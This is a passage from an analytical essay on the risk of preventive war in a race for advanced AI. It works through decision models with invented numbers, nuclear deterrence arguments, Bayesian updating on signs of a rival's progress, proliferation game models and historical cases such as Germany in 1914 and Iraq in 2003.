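The attack condition offers one way to understand this result. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must act while AGI is still a forecast, so its leader may doubt both *p* and *L*. It also faces a rival whose forces are intact. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what the technology can do. It may be able to use AGI to find the follower's laboratories and to limit retaliation. For that state, *p* is the chance that the follower will catch up, and *L* is what it would lose by having to share. With invented numbers:

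| | *q* | *p* | *L* | Expected benefit | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a rival's monopoly | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50 | 9 | 30 |
| Preserving one's own monopoly | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40 | 25.2 | 15 |

Only the monopolist attacks, but this result depends on its values for *L* and *C*, and both are debatable. Its *L* could be much smaller, because a monopolist that lets its rival catch up returns to rough equality, whereas a state that fails to stop a monopoly may end up at another's mercy. If *L* is 20, the monopolist's expected benefit falls to 12.6 and it no longer attacks. Its lower *C* is also doubtful if the follower has nuclear weapons that AGI cannot neutralize. With *C* back at 30, the monopolist again stays at peace.

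The argument has little historical support. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it, even though the Soviet Union could not have retaliated in kind. One case is not conclusive, and a state with an AGI monopoly might be more tempted to attack if AGI also made attacking easier. Still, the case is a reason to keep the absolute probability low.

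"More likely" is also ambiguous in a way that affects numerical estimates. It can refer to the chance that a state attacks in a given situation, or to how much attacks in that situation add to the total risk. Suppose a state with a monopoly has a 10 percent chance of attacking, while a state that sees a rival's monopoly coming has a 4 percent chance. If a monopoly long enough to be worth defending arises in one future out of five, attacks to preserve one add 2 percentage points to the total risk. If a state sees a rival's monopoly coming in three futures out of five, attacks to prevent one add 2.4 points, even though a state in that position is less likely to attack than a monopolist.

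The working paper's original abstract compares the chances of preventive *war*. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also changes the wording, and its abstract compares the chances of preventive *attacks*. It still describes the probability of war as low, but that could be true even if sabotage were common.

Clark concludes more bluntly that conflict over AI will probably depend mainly on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled," or convinced of the technology's enormous power. He sees a trap for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely. The difficulty is real, but Clark's label combines beliefs that the framework separates. A president could be AGI-pilled and still see no reason for war, perhaps because every major power seems likely to have AGI within a year of the first country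 to build it. Advisers could also explain in the same briefing how powerful AI might become and how hard it would be to keep a lead.

### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence survives

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that whether a country has nuclear weapons matters more than almost anything AGI could add. Iraq had no nuclear weapons when its army lost 3,000 tanks in 1991.

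Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state with nuclear weapons therefore no longer needs as many soldiers or factories as its enemies to be safe from invasion. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AGI could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

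Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome.

To undo all this, AGI would have to enable either a nearly perfect defense or a first strike that destroys every weapon the enemy could fire back. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

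A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. As a rough illustration, if an operation had 1,000 independent steps, all essential and each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, it would have only a 37 percent chance of success. A real plan would have backups, but the planners could not know how reliable they were. The defender could also make the task harder by using decoys or moving its submarines to inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might work for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

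Fearon thinks perfect defense would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys. Even if a shield stopped them all, a determined state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into its ports on underwater drones.

Fearon also argues that no intelligence could break the laws of physics, or foresee which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. The one exception he admits is an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or of the people who run its nuclear forces. In that case he is "not sure what could be done," and doubts that nuclear weapons would even be among the five biggest problems. He adds that useful debate about policy becomes difficult if people may imagine AGI having any power they like.

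The most serious replies concern speed. In a 2026 paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Submarine detection could then surpass a new class's ability to hide before the last submarine in that class entered service. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that an attacker with better AI could defeat each new countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next. Pimpale estimates that turning a sufficient lead in AI into this capability would take two to five years.

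Fearon lists many countermeasures, but a state would have to carry them out in time. He acknowledges that AGI might weaken nuclear forces as states deploy them today, and that the race to restore them would bring its own dangers. His argument that nobody could test a disarming strike is harder to answer, because faster research would not let the attacker rehearse one at full scale. At most, the objections make a temporary period of vulnerability plausible.

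### What Fearon's argument does to war risk

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that came second would keep its government and core territory, so its true loss would be limited, though it may still be substantial. He allows that AGI could help a state take "marginal territory," and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. He also expects AI to make propaganda and political subversion worse.

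War risk falls only to the extent that leaders accept this. Suppose a leader would lose 100 if AGI defeated nuclear deterrence and 20 if it didn't. The leader is 90 percent sure that the rival will get AGI first, and is considering an attack with *q* = 0.5 and *C* = 20.

| Leader's confidence that deterrence survives | *L* | Expected benefit of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 28 | 12.6 |
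| 50 percent | 60 | 27 |

With these numbers, the leader attacks if their confidence in deterrence is below about 69 percent. Fearon does not have to convince leaders completely, but moderately persuasive doubts about his argument could matter even if he is right. His strongest point is that nobody can test a disarming strike, but this also means nobody can stage a test to reassure a frightened government.

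The argument affects a state with an AGI monopoly differently. If its leaders accept Fearon's view, they expect that a nuclear-armed follower could still retaliate, so *C* stays high. Accepting his view would therefore discourage attacks to preserve a monopoly as well as attacks to prevent one. According to a commentary from LawAI, a research institute, the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and everyone is in grave danger if it fails, whoever wins. A leader who is unsure whether deterrence will survive has to weigh both outcomes.

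Fearon considers one question about belief, which is whether a leader who thought AGI had improved the odds of a disarming nuclear strike would try one. He guesses that this is unlikely, because few leaders would think the gains worth the risk. He worries more that fear on both sides could lead one of them to fire first in a crisis, and Rendall and his coauthors share this worry. His guess about disarming strikes is sensible for a state that has AGI and is considering using nuclear weapons, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a state that is falling behind would bomb or sabotage data centers.

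A frightened state could improve its own nuclear forces instead of starting a war. Fearon expects this response, and it would usually be safer. Whether leaders choose it depends on whether they think they have time, so their belief about speed matters here too.

### When a model assumes that the winner takes all

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) assumes that the loser of the race would keep almost nothing, whereas Fearon argues that it would keep its most important protection. In Tan's model, two states choose when to deploy AGI and cannot attack each other, and "preemption" means deploying before the rival does.

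Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the two states divide a prize worth *V*. The second state gets a share *S* and the first gets the rest. With probability 1 − π the AGI escapes control, and both states lose *D*. So:

- deploying first is worth (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- coming second is worth *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares them. If *S* is below one half, a state prefers to deploy first when the prize exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the disaster would be.

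Tan sets *S* at about zero, arguing that the winner would dominate the loser in every field. If *I* is 10, π is 0.5 and *D* is 100, a state deploys once the prize is above 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. At a prize of 60, going first is worth −30 and coming second is worth −50, so each state hurries to deploy even though it expects deployment to be harmful. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region."

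To include leaders' beliefs, the model would need each leader's own estimate of *S*. Setting *S* at zero for everyone means that both leaders expect a total and lasting loss from coming second, which is roughly the top row of the first table. A leader who thinks the second state would keep 40 percent of the prize will not deploy until the prize is above 100. If the prize is 60, this leader waits, because going first is worth −42 and coming second is worth −38. Another leader in the same position, with the same technology and fear of disaster, deploys at once if they estimate *S* at zero.

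Tan proposes to raise *S* with a windfall clause, an agreement to share the proceeds of AGI. If the second state were sure of half the proceeds, neither state would have a reason to hurry. But a change in leaders' beliefs could have the same effect without a treaty, and a treaty would have no effect if leaders expected the winner to break it, which is the commitment problem again.

The model could accommodate this change quite easily, because Tan already includes a variant in which each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If a leader puts the chance of safety at 50 percent for their own system and 40 percent for the rival's, going first seems to reduce the expected damage by 0.1 × 100 = 10. In the example, this offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the leader deploys for any prize, however small. The disaster no longer cancels out, and a leader who fears it more acts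 sooner.

The comparison also depends on the belief that the rival will accelerate. Tan treats this as a fact, on the grounds that the race is already under way, and so leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. In that case both would get zero, which is better than either −30 or −50. A RAND report instead models states as deciding whether to accelerate by weighing the *perceived* benefits of moving first against the *perceived* risks, which is closer to what is needed to estimate war risk.

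Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which the threat of retaliation makes waiting safe, and says that the race has no equivalent of a second strike. Fearon would answer that a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would still have its second strike. If so, *S* cannot be close to zero for the things such a state values most. To predict what leaders will do, a modeler needs to know which argument they would find more convincing.

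### Germany and the rise of Russia

In 1914 Russia was the rising power, and German leaders held strong views on each part of the stakes. Russia had more than twice Germany's population, and that year it adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army by roughly two-fifths by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border sooner. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France while Russia was still mobilizing, so the railways threatened the whole plan.

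The expected shift was therefore large, due within about three years, and hard to reverse. Many German officers also thought a war with Russia was bound to come. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was inevitable "and the sooner the better." In the spring of 1914 he urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. In terms of the attack condition, Moltke thought that *L* was large and growing and that *q* would soon fall.

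Russia had looked much weaker a few years earlier. Japan had defeated it in 1905, revolution had followed, and in 1909 it backed down when Germany demanded that it accept Austria's annexation of Bosnia. William Wohlforth's 1987 article "The Perception of Power" compared European statesmen's views of Russia with measures of its material strength. Russia was growing and rearming, but the views changed much more sharply than the measures did. Within a decade, statesmen went from dismissing Russia as weak to expecting it to become immensely powerful.

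A modeler who estimated Germany's *L* in 1909 from population and steel output, and updated it as those figures rose, would have missed most of the change in German opinion. A model that raises leaders' beliefs about the stakes in step with AI test scores could fail in the same way. A better model would let *L* stay too low for years and then jump after a striking event.

It is hard to say whether the Germans were right about Russia, because the war their leaders chose to risk kept their forecast from being tested. The Russian army lost badly at Tannenberg in August 1914, and the Tsar's government collapsed in 1917, the year Moltke had dreaded. But if Russia had stayed at peace, it might have finished its program and become as strong as he feared.

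Historians also disagree about how much this fear explains. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that German leaders deliberately brought on a general war because they expected Russia to overtake them. Fritz Fischer, whose 1961 book started the modern debate, put more weight on Germany's ambition to become a world power. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility among several governments. Some of the most quoted evidence is also doubtful. Jagow wrote down his conversation with Moltke only later. The July 1914 entries in the diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to the German chancellor, record the chancellor's dread of Russia's growth, but historians have questioned the diary.

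These disagreements affect how a modeler uses the case. If Copeland is right, a large *L* accounts for most of the German decision. If Fischer is right, German leaders also wanted the gains from victory, which the attack condition omits unless the modeler subtracts them from *C*. If Clark is right, even a perfect account of German beliefs would leave out the decisions in Vienna, St. Petersburg and Paris that helped turn a Balkan crisis into a general war.

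## Beliefs about how close the rival is

A leader considering an attack has to judge how close the rival is to AGI as well as what is at stake. The leader's belief about the rival's progress largely determines *p*, the chance that the rival gets AGI first. Officials in Beijing can count the chips American companies buy, estimate how much electricity their data centers use, test the AI models they publish and try to steal the ones they don't. American officials can do the same with Chinese laboratories. None of this evidence is conclusive, so a model of war risk needs a rule for how new evidence changes a leader's belief.

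### Learning from noisy signs

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a leader starts with a 10 percent chance that the rival is within a year of AGI, then learns that a data center is drawing far more power than its owner's customers seem to need. The leader thinks there would be an 80 percent chance of this if the rival were that close, and a 20 percent chance if it were not.

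In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations like this one, the rival is close in 100, and the sign appears in 80 of those. It also appears in 180 of the other 900. The leader should therefore raise the estimate from 10 percent to 80 / (80 + 180), or about 31 percent.

Suppose a spy then reports a secret training run, and this second sign is as reliable as the first and independent of it. It would appear in 64 of the 80 dangerous situations and 36 of the 180 harmless ones, so the belief rises to 64 / (64 + 36), or 64 percent.

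The arithmetic is quicker with odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each sign is four times as likely if the rival is close, so it multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 4 to 9 after the first sign and 16 to 9 after the second. If a sign the leader was looking for doesn't appear, the odds are divided by four.

Suppose this leader attacks when *p* is above 0.4, as in an earlier example. If *p* equals the belief that the rival is close, the leader stays at peace after the first sign and attacks after the second, so the decision to attack depends on whether the second sign is new evidence. If the spy's informant had only heard about the data center and guessed the rest, both reports come from one source and the belief should stay at 31 percent. A leader who counts the second report anyway would raise the belief above 0.4 by mistake and start a war.

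Sources can also partly overlap. Suppose once the first sign has appeared, the second follows 90 percent of the time if the rival is close and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. The second sign then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raising the belief to 40 percent.

Many signs of AI progress are much weaker than the ones in this example. A company close to AGI would almost certainly buy a lot of chips, but so would a company with many customers. If the probability of a huge chip order is 95 percent for a company close to AGI and 80 percent for one that isn't, seeing the order raises the belief that the company is close from 10 percent to less than 12. In the RAND collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical, which makes most outward signs ambiguous. Kreps, a political scientist, adds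 in her own chapter that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because much of the progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters.

Published models are more informative, but they can also mislead. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, point out that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly and succeed when it has more computing power. A foreign agency that tests the model with little computing power would underestimate it. A published model also reveals more about what its laboratory can do now if the delay before publication is short. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for the RAND collection, notes that companies used to hold some models back for many months, whereas by 2025 outside testing took days or weeks.

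### False alarms and missed warnings

A leader raises a false alarm by believing that a rival is close to AGI when it is not, and misses a warning by failing to see that the rival is close when it is. The 1,000 situations show how a leader makes fewer of one error by making more of the other.

| The leader takes alarm when | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first sign appears | 80 | 180 | 20 |
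| both signs appear | 64 | 36 | 36 |

If every alarm led to an attack, waiting for the second sign would cut the number of attacks from 260 to 100 and the number of mistaken ones from 180 to 36. It would also result in 16 more missed warnings. These do not add to the risk of preventive attack, since a leader who sees no danger has no reason to strike, but a leader who dreads missing a warning will accept more false alarms.

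Starting beliefs matter as much as evidence. A leader who starts at one in a thousand instead of one in ten is still below 2 percent after both signs. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes a similar case in 1973, when Israel had ample intelligence that Egypt and Syria meant to attack but gave more weight to its preconception that they would not. During the Second World War, the Japanese government knew about the science behind the atomic bomb but judged the weapon infeasible. Under Bayes' rule, a leader who puts the chance of AGI at exactly zero will never change their mind. Real people do, usually after a shock, so a modeler should probably avoid zeros.

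A rival government knows that others are watching and chooses what to build and what to hide, but Bayes' rule treats the signs as if nature produced them. Three models of nuclear programs deal with this problem, and Burdette and Demelash cite two of them in their work on AGI.

### A rival that can build in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. The usual account of preventive war treats these shifts as happening on their own, like economic growth. If an adversary can see the investment decision perfectly, the threat of attack is enough to deter it, and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, the government may be tempted to present a finished weapon as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the adversary may strike without conclusive evidence that any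 program exists.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. A target state decides in secret whether to start a program. Starting it lowers the target's payoff by 10, and completing it adds 50. Its adversary has some chance of detecting a real program and gets no false alarms. If the adversary attacks, it destroys any program, the target loses 40 and the adversary loses 30. The adversary would lose 60 from a completed program, so it attacks if it thinks the chance that a program exists is above one half.

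Suppose first that the attacker detects half of all programs and strikes only when it has proof. For the target, building is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 − 10 = −5. So the target doesn't build, the attacker can work this out, and there is no war.

If the attacker detects only 30 percent of programs, building is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 13 to the target, so the target is tempted to build. But an attacker that was sure the target was building would strike without proof, and then the target would do better not to build. The only stable result is for both to be unpredictable, with the target building 59 percent of the time and an attacker that has detected nothing striking 57 percent of the time. In 23 percent of all cases, the attacker strikes a state with no program.

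In this version of the model, better intelligence lowers the risk and eliminates it once the attacker can detect more than about 44 percent of programs. If better weapons reduce the attacker's losses in an attack from 30 to 20, the target builds less often, but the share of cases in which the attacker strikes a state with no program rises from 23 to 33 percent.

The peaceful result depends on the target being able to hold back. That is doubtful for AI, because private companies are building the technology for profit and would continue whatever foreign governments threatened. Suppose the target has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous program and its government cannot change this. An adversary with no intelligence about the program never attacks, because 30 percent is below the one-half threshold for attacking. An adversary with perfect intelligence attacks whenever the program exists,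 so better intelligence raises the risk of war from zero to 30 percent. Whether transparency would bring peace in the case of AI therefore depends on whether Washington or Beijing could stop its own companies, and whether it would want to.

### Suspicion that grows without news

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model a suspected nuclear program that has two stages. In each period, the program may move from the first stage to the second, or from the second to a finished bomb. The observing state sometimes learns which stage the program is in. In the case that matters most here, it attacks as soon as it learns that the program has reached the second stage. If it learns that the program is still in the first, it relaxes and starts counting periods again.

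An observer who hears nothing about a rival's program grows more suspicious simply because time passes. Suppose a program has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the second stage and, once there, a 10 percent chance each year of finishing. Under Bas and Coe's formula, an observer who hears nothing should put the chance that the program is in the second stage at 18 percent after one year, 32 percent after two, 43 percent after three and 52 percent after four. An observer who attacks once that chance reaches 50 percent would therefore attack after four years. There would still be a 48 percent chance that the program was in its first stage, which would make the attack what Bas and Coe call a mistaken war.

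The effect of better monitoring is less obvious. The table uses the same yearly chances, with an observer who always attacks after four silent years.

| Chance of news each year | War | Mistaken war | Rival finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 84 percent | 27 percent | 16 percent |
| 80 percent | 88 percent | 0.3 percent | 12 percent |

The figures for war are so high because the game goes on until somebody attacks or the bomb is ready, so the comparison between the rows is more useful. Better monitoring nearly eliminates mistaken wars, but it also exposes more programs in their second stage, and the total risk of war rises slightly. Bas and Coe find that this pattern is general, although better-informed observers are also willing to wait longer. The exception is when monitoring is poor and the observer is impatient. Better monitoring can then reassure the observer more than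 it alarms them, which makes war less likely and a finished bomb more likely. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, an article in the Chicago Policy Review, describes the observer in this situation as complacent.

Bas and Coe also tested the model on the historical record. According to the Chicago Policy Review, their data include 219 peacetime cases. States rarely attacked even when analysts thought a program was less than four years from success. They did so in about 6 percent of those cases, compared with 1.9 percent when analysts thought success was further away. They were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed less than four years away. The direction of these differences fits the model, but at those rates the data can contain at most 13 attacks, and possibly as few as four.

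Some of the best-known attacks fit the model badly because the attackers did not wait until a bomb was imminent. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Bas and Coe classify both programs as far from success because neither country had finished building its reactor. One plausible reason for attacking early is that a reactor is easier to destroy before it starts running, so *q* in the attack condition was about to fall. A leader who expects a rival to move its data centers underground might likewise attack with a fairly low estimate of the rival's progress.

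Bas and Coe read the evidence as showing that American analysts had concluded by 2001 that North Korea already had the bomb, and had probably had it since the mid-1990s. At no point in the program's final phase did the analysts believe that North Korea was close to a bomb but didn't yet have one. Progress in AI could easily cause leaders to make the same jump, from believing that a rival is not yet close to AGI to believing that it is too late to stop it.

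The idea that silence feeds suspicion applies well to AI. If a leading laboratory stopped publishing, foreign officials might reasonably become more worried each year. But Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns at once when a program succeeds, as they would after a nuclear test, and AGI might arrive without such a signal. Suppose a program has a 10 percent chance each year of reaching the second stage and, once there, a 30 percent chance each year of finishing. If success is visible, an observer who has seen nothing for ten years puts the chance that the program is in its second stage at only 24 percent, because a program that had got that far would probably have finished by now. If success is invisible, the chance that the rival has at least reached the second stage is 65 percent and still rising.

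The model also assumes that there is no war once the bomb exists. But a state might attack a rival that already had AGI, particularly if it doubted that the rival had put the technology to military use.

### Attacking after an all-clear

A state accused of having a secret program may be able to prove its innocence. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, add this option:

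1. The target builds a bomb in secret, refrains from building one, or refrains and opens its facilities to inspectors.
2. If the facilities stay closed, the attacker's intelligence system reports "bomb" or "no bomb." Both states know how often it is right.
3. The attacker decides whether to strike.

The attacker would rather strike a state that has no bomb than leave its enemy with one. Some targets would lose little by accepting inspection, but others would rather be attacked than allow it, perhaps because they would look weak at home. The attacker can't tell which kind it faces.

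The main result is that the attacker is aggressive when its intelligence is weak and cautious when it is accurate, at least when the target badly wants the bomb. In the table, the 80 percent column is the article's own example, and the other column uses the same formulas with a higher accuracy.

| | 80 percent accurate | 95 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds | 74 percent | 6 percent |
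| Attack after a report of "bomb" | always | 90 percent |
| Attack after a report of "no bomb" | 37.5 percent | never |
| Overall chance of attack | 73 percent | 9 percent |

The 37.5 percent chance of attack is surprising because it applies even when the target has no bomb and the intelligence system has correctly reported this. In the 80 percent column, only targets that hate inspection stay closed, and they build a bomb 82 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a report of "no bomb" lowers the attacker's belief that the target has one from 82 to 53 percent. At 53 percent, with these payoffs, the attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting. Attacks that follow a correct report of "no bomb" occur in about 5 percent of all cases.

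When intelligence is highly accurate, the target expects to be caught and rarely builds a bomb. A report of "bomb" is then quite likely to be an error, so the attacker is also only 53 percent sure that it is correct. The same report can therefore mean very different things depending on what the attacker expected the target to do. Jelnov and colleagues conclude, oddly, that a target might benefit from leaking information to its enemy's spies.

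Better intelligence can still make an attack more likely, because it weakens targets' reason to accept inspection. With the article's payoffs, raising the accuracy from 83 to 84 percent increases the overall chance of attack from 71 to 78 percent. At that point, targets that had opened their facilities decide the risk of staying closed is worth taking, and some start building. A modeler who assumed that better spying always made war less likely would miss this.

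The lesson about refusing inspection seems to hold for AI, since a laboratory that refused all outside testing while others accepted it would look suspicious, whatever its reasons. But inspection is much less able to allay suspicion about AI than about nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for a reactor or enriched uranium, but code, as Kreps notes, can be copied, concealed or selectively disclosed. A government that opened every known data center would still have trouble proving that no powerful model was running somewhere else.

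The attacks in this model are also limited strikes on a weaker state. But China and the United States can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, and each is trying to build AGI while fearing that the other will, so each is both a target and a potential attacker. It also seems unlikely that both would know how accurate the other's spies are, when they may not even know how accurate their own are.

### Iraq in 2003

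The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their main stated reason was that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies had judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also concluded, with less confidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could probably make a bomb by 2007 to 2009, or within a year if it bought the nuclear material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

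The estimate was a false alarm, but it came after an earlier underestimate. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program was much further advanced than Western governments had believed. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* put Saddam only months from a weapon, though other estimates were longer. Having missed so much, analysts had good reason to be more suspicious the next time.

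Debs and Monteiro's theory broadly fits the Iraq case. Washington could not be sure that Iraq was not arming, Iraq could not credibly promise never to arm (the commitment problem again), and Washington attacked without conclusive evidence. Jelnov and colleagues can explain why Saddam did not show that he had no such weapons. He thought that admitting it would weaken him at home and encourage Iran and Israel to attack, and he expected his regime to survive any war. Another article, *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, considers a target that wants to provoke an attack to win support, but that motive isn't needed to explain Saddam's behavior.

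American agencies expressed high confidence in weapons that did not exist, which is harder to reconcile with these models. In the 2017 model, an attacker that strikes after an all-clear puts the chance of a bomb at only 53 percent, so it knows it may well be wrong. The model cannot produce the agencies' error because, according to the paper, its intelligence system is a machine and not a human assessor.

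The belief also hardly changed when new evidence arrived. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and had open access to many suspected sites, though Iraq did not cooperate fully. On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Many officials took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, whereas all three models imply that better information should have mattered.

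The earlier Bayes example can reproduce this. After two signs, the leader's belief is at 64 percent. A third sign fails to appear, which should lower the belief to 31 percent. A leader who dismisses the missing sign as concealment stays at 64 percent and attacks. Dismissing it would be reasonable if a rival close to AGI could hide the sign almost every time, but the example assumes that such a rival would probably show it.

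Analysts also made the double-counting error. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Another defector seemed to confirm it, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already judged him a fabricator. Atran (2006), in *A Failure of Imagination*, recalls lessons drawn decades earlier by Reginald Jones, Britain's head of scientific intelligence in the Second World War. Jones warned against passing unchecked facts to political leaders, wanted intelligence services to ignore what those leaders hoped to hear, and thought disaffected nationals were usually the least reliable source on an enemy's weapons.

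Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the intelligence failure, thought that the analysts' main conclusion was plausible given Iraq's past behavior, and that better work would have made them less certain without leading them to the right answer. If so, bias better explains why the analysts were so confident than why they suspected Iraq. Others doubt that intelligence drove the decision to go to war. A British memo from July 2002 records the head of MI6 reporting that Washington already saw war as inevitable and was fitting the intelligence to the policy. In that case, more accurate intelligence might have changed the public argument for war without preventing it.

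On balance, the models explain how a government could attack an unarmed Iraq while reasoning well, but bias better explains what this government believed in March 2003. An estimate of the risk of war over AGI needs to allow for both sound reasoning and bias. The modeler can do this by setting one parameter for how reliable the signs are and another for how reliable the leader thinks they are. If both signs in the Bayes example have a true likelihood ratio of four, but the leader treats each ratio as eight, the leader's belief rises to 88 percent instead of 64.

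### Ambiguity or speed

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, rather than the arrival itself, because states cannot yet tell what their rivals can do or what they intend. She draws on an article by Jervis about the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures frighten another. She writes that American and Soviet leaders were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962 and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Uncertainty about a rival's progress lasts longer if AGI takes longer to arrive, so she concludes that a faster race toward AGI could be safer, provided that it is also more transparent.

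Kreps uses "transparency" to mean published test results and visible use of computing power, not open laboratories. States and companies could also track chips, audit hardware and measure energy use. She expects AGI to help by simulating how a crisis might unfold, so that leaders misread each other less often. She concedes that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own, and that China might prefer secrecy.

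Brundage thinks the speed of AI development is the danger. He argues that companies racing each other already cut corners on safety and security. As he described them in 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed each company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. He also thinks the pace and complexity of change would make international crises likely, and that the leading companies are not ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models. Theft matters for beliefs about how close a rival is because a rival that steals a model can catch up without buying chips or showing any of the usual signs of progress.

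Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote has looked more like Brundage's forecast. If AGI is that close, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, which makes Kreps's reason for going faster much weaker.

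The disagreement depends on whether faster progress raises the yearly risk of a preventive attack. To use invented numbers, if each ambiguous year carries a 1 percent risk, 20 such years carry a total risk of about 18 percent, and three years carry about 3 percent. Kreps is right if the yearly risk stays the same. But faster progress could raise it, since leaders would have less time to check alarming reports and the shift in power would be more abrupt. If the yearly risk rose to about 6.5 percent, three years would carry the same total risk as 20 years at 1 percent.

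Bas and Coe give Brundage some support. In their model, a large increase in the speed of a program generally makes the observer attack sooner, and both war and mistaken war become more likely. A small increase makes war less likely, because the observer waits just as long and the program more often finishes before the attack.

Ambiguity may also be less dangerous than Kreps thinks, because a leader who isn't sure that the rival will pull ahead has a reason to wait. Most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that models without this uncertainty predict too much war.

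Her argument for transparency is stronger than her argument for speed, because better information prevents attacks on rivals that are nowhere near AGI. But it can't reassure anyone about a rival that is close. If both governments could see that an American company was six months from AGI, a Chinese leader who expected AGI to bring decisive advantage would have a stronger reason to attack than if the evidence were ambiguous.

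## When the two capitals believe different things

A model of war between two states needs a set of beliefs for each state. Washington has its own estimates of *p*, *L*, *q* and *C* for an attack on China's AI program, and Beijing has its own for an attack on the American one. Beijing might put the chance that the United States gets AGI first at 80 percent while Washington puts it at 50, and a modeler needs both figures to predict what each capital will do.

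It also matters why the capitals disagree, because some disagreements end when governments share what they know and others don't.

### Different information and different starting assumptions

Two governments can disagree because they have seen different evidence. This can easily happen with AI because a data center is much easier to see from outside than the algorithms running in it, as Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. Suppose both capitals start with a 10 percent chance that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. Washington then sees a secret test result that is four times as likely if AGI would bring that advantage as if it would not, which raises its estimate to 31 percent. Beijing has not seen the result and stays at 10 percent. If Washington shared the result and Beijing trusted it, the two would agree.

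Now suppose that neither capital has any secrets, but Washington starts with a 50 percent estimate that AGI would bring decisive advantage, and Beijing starts with 2 percent. Several public breakthroughs follow, and both capitals consider each one four times as likely if AGI would bring that advantage as if it would not.

| Breakthroughs so far | Washington's estimate | Beijing's estimate |
|---|---|---|
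| 0 | 50 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 | 80 percent | 8 percent |
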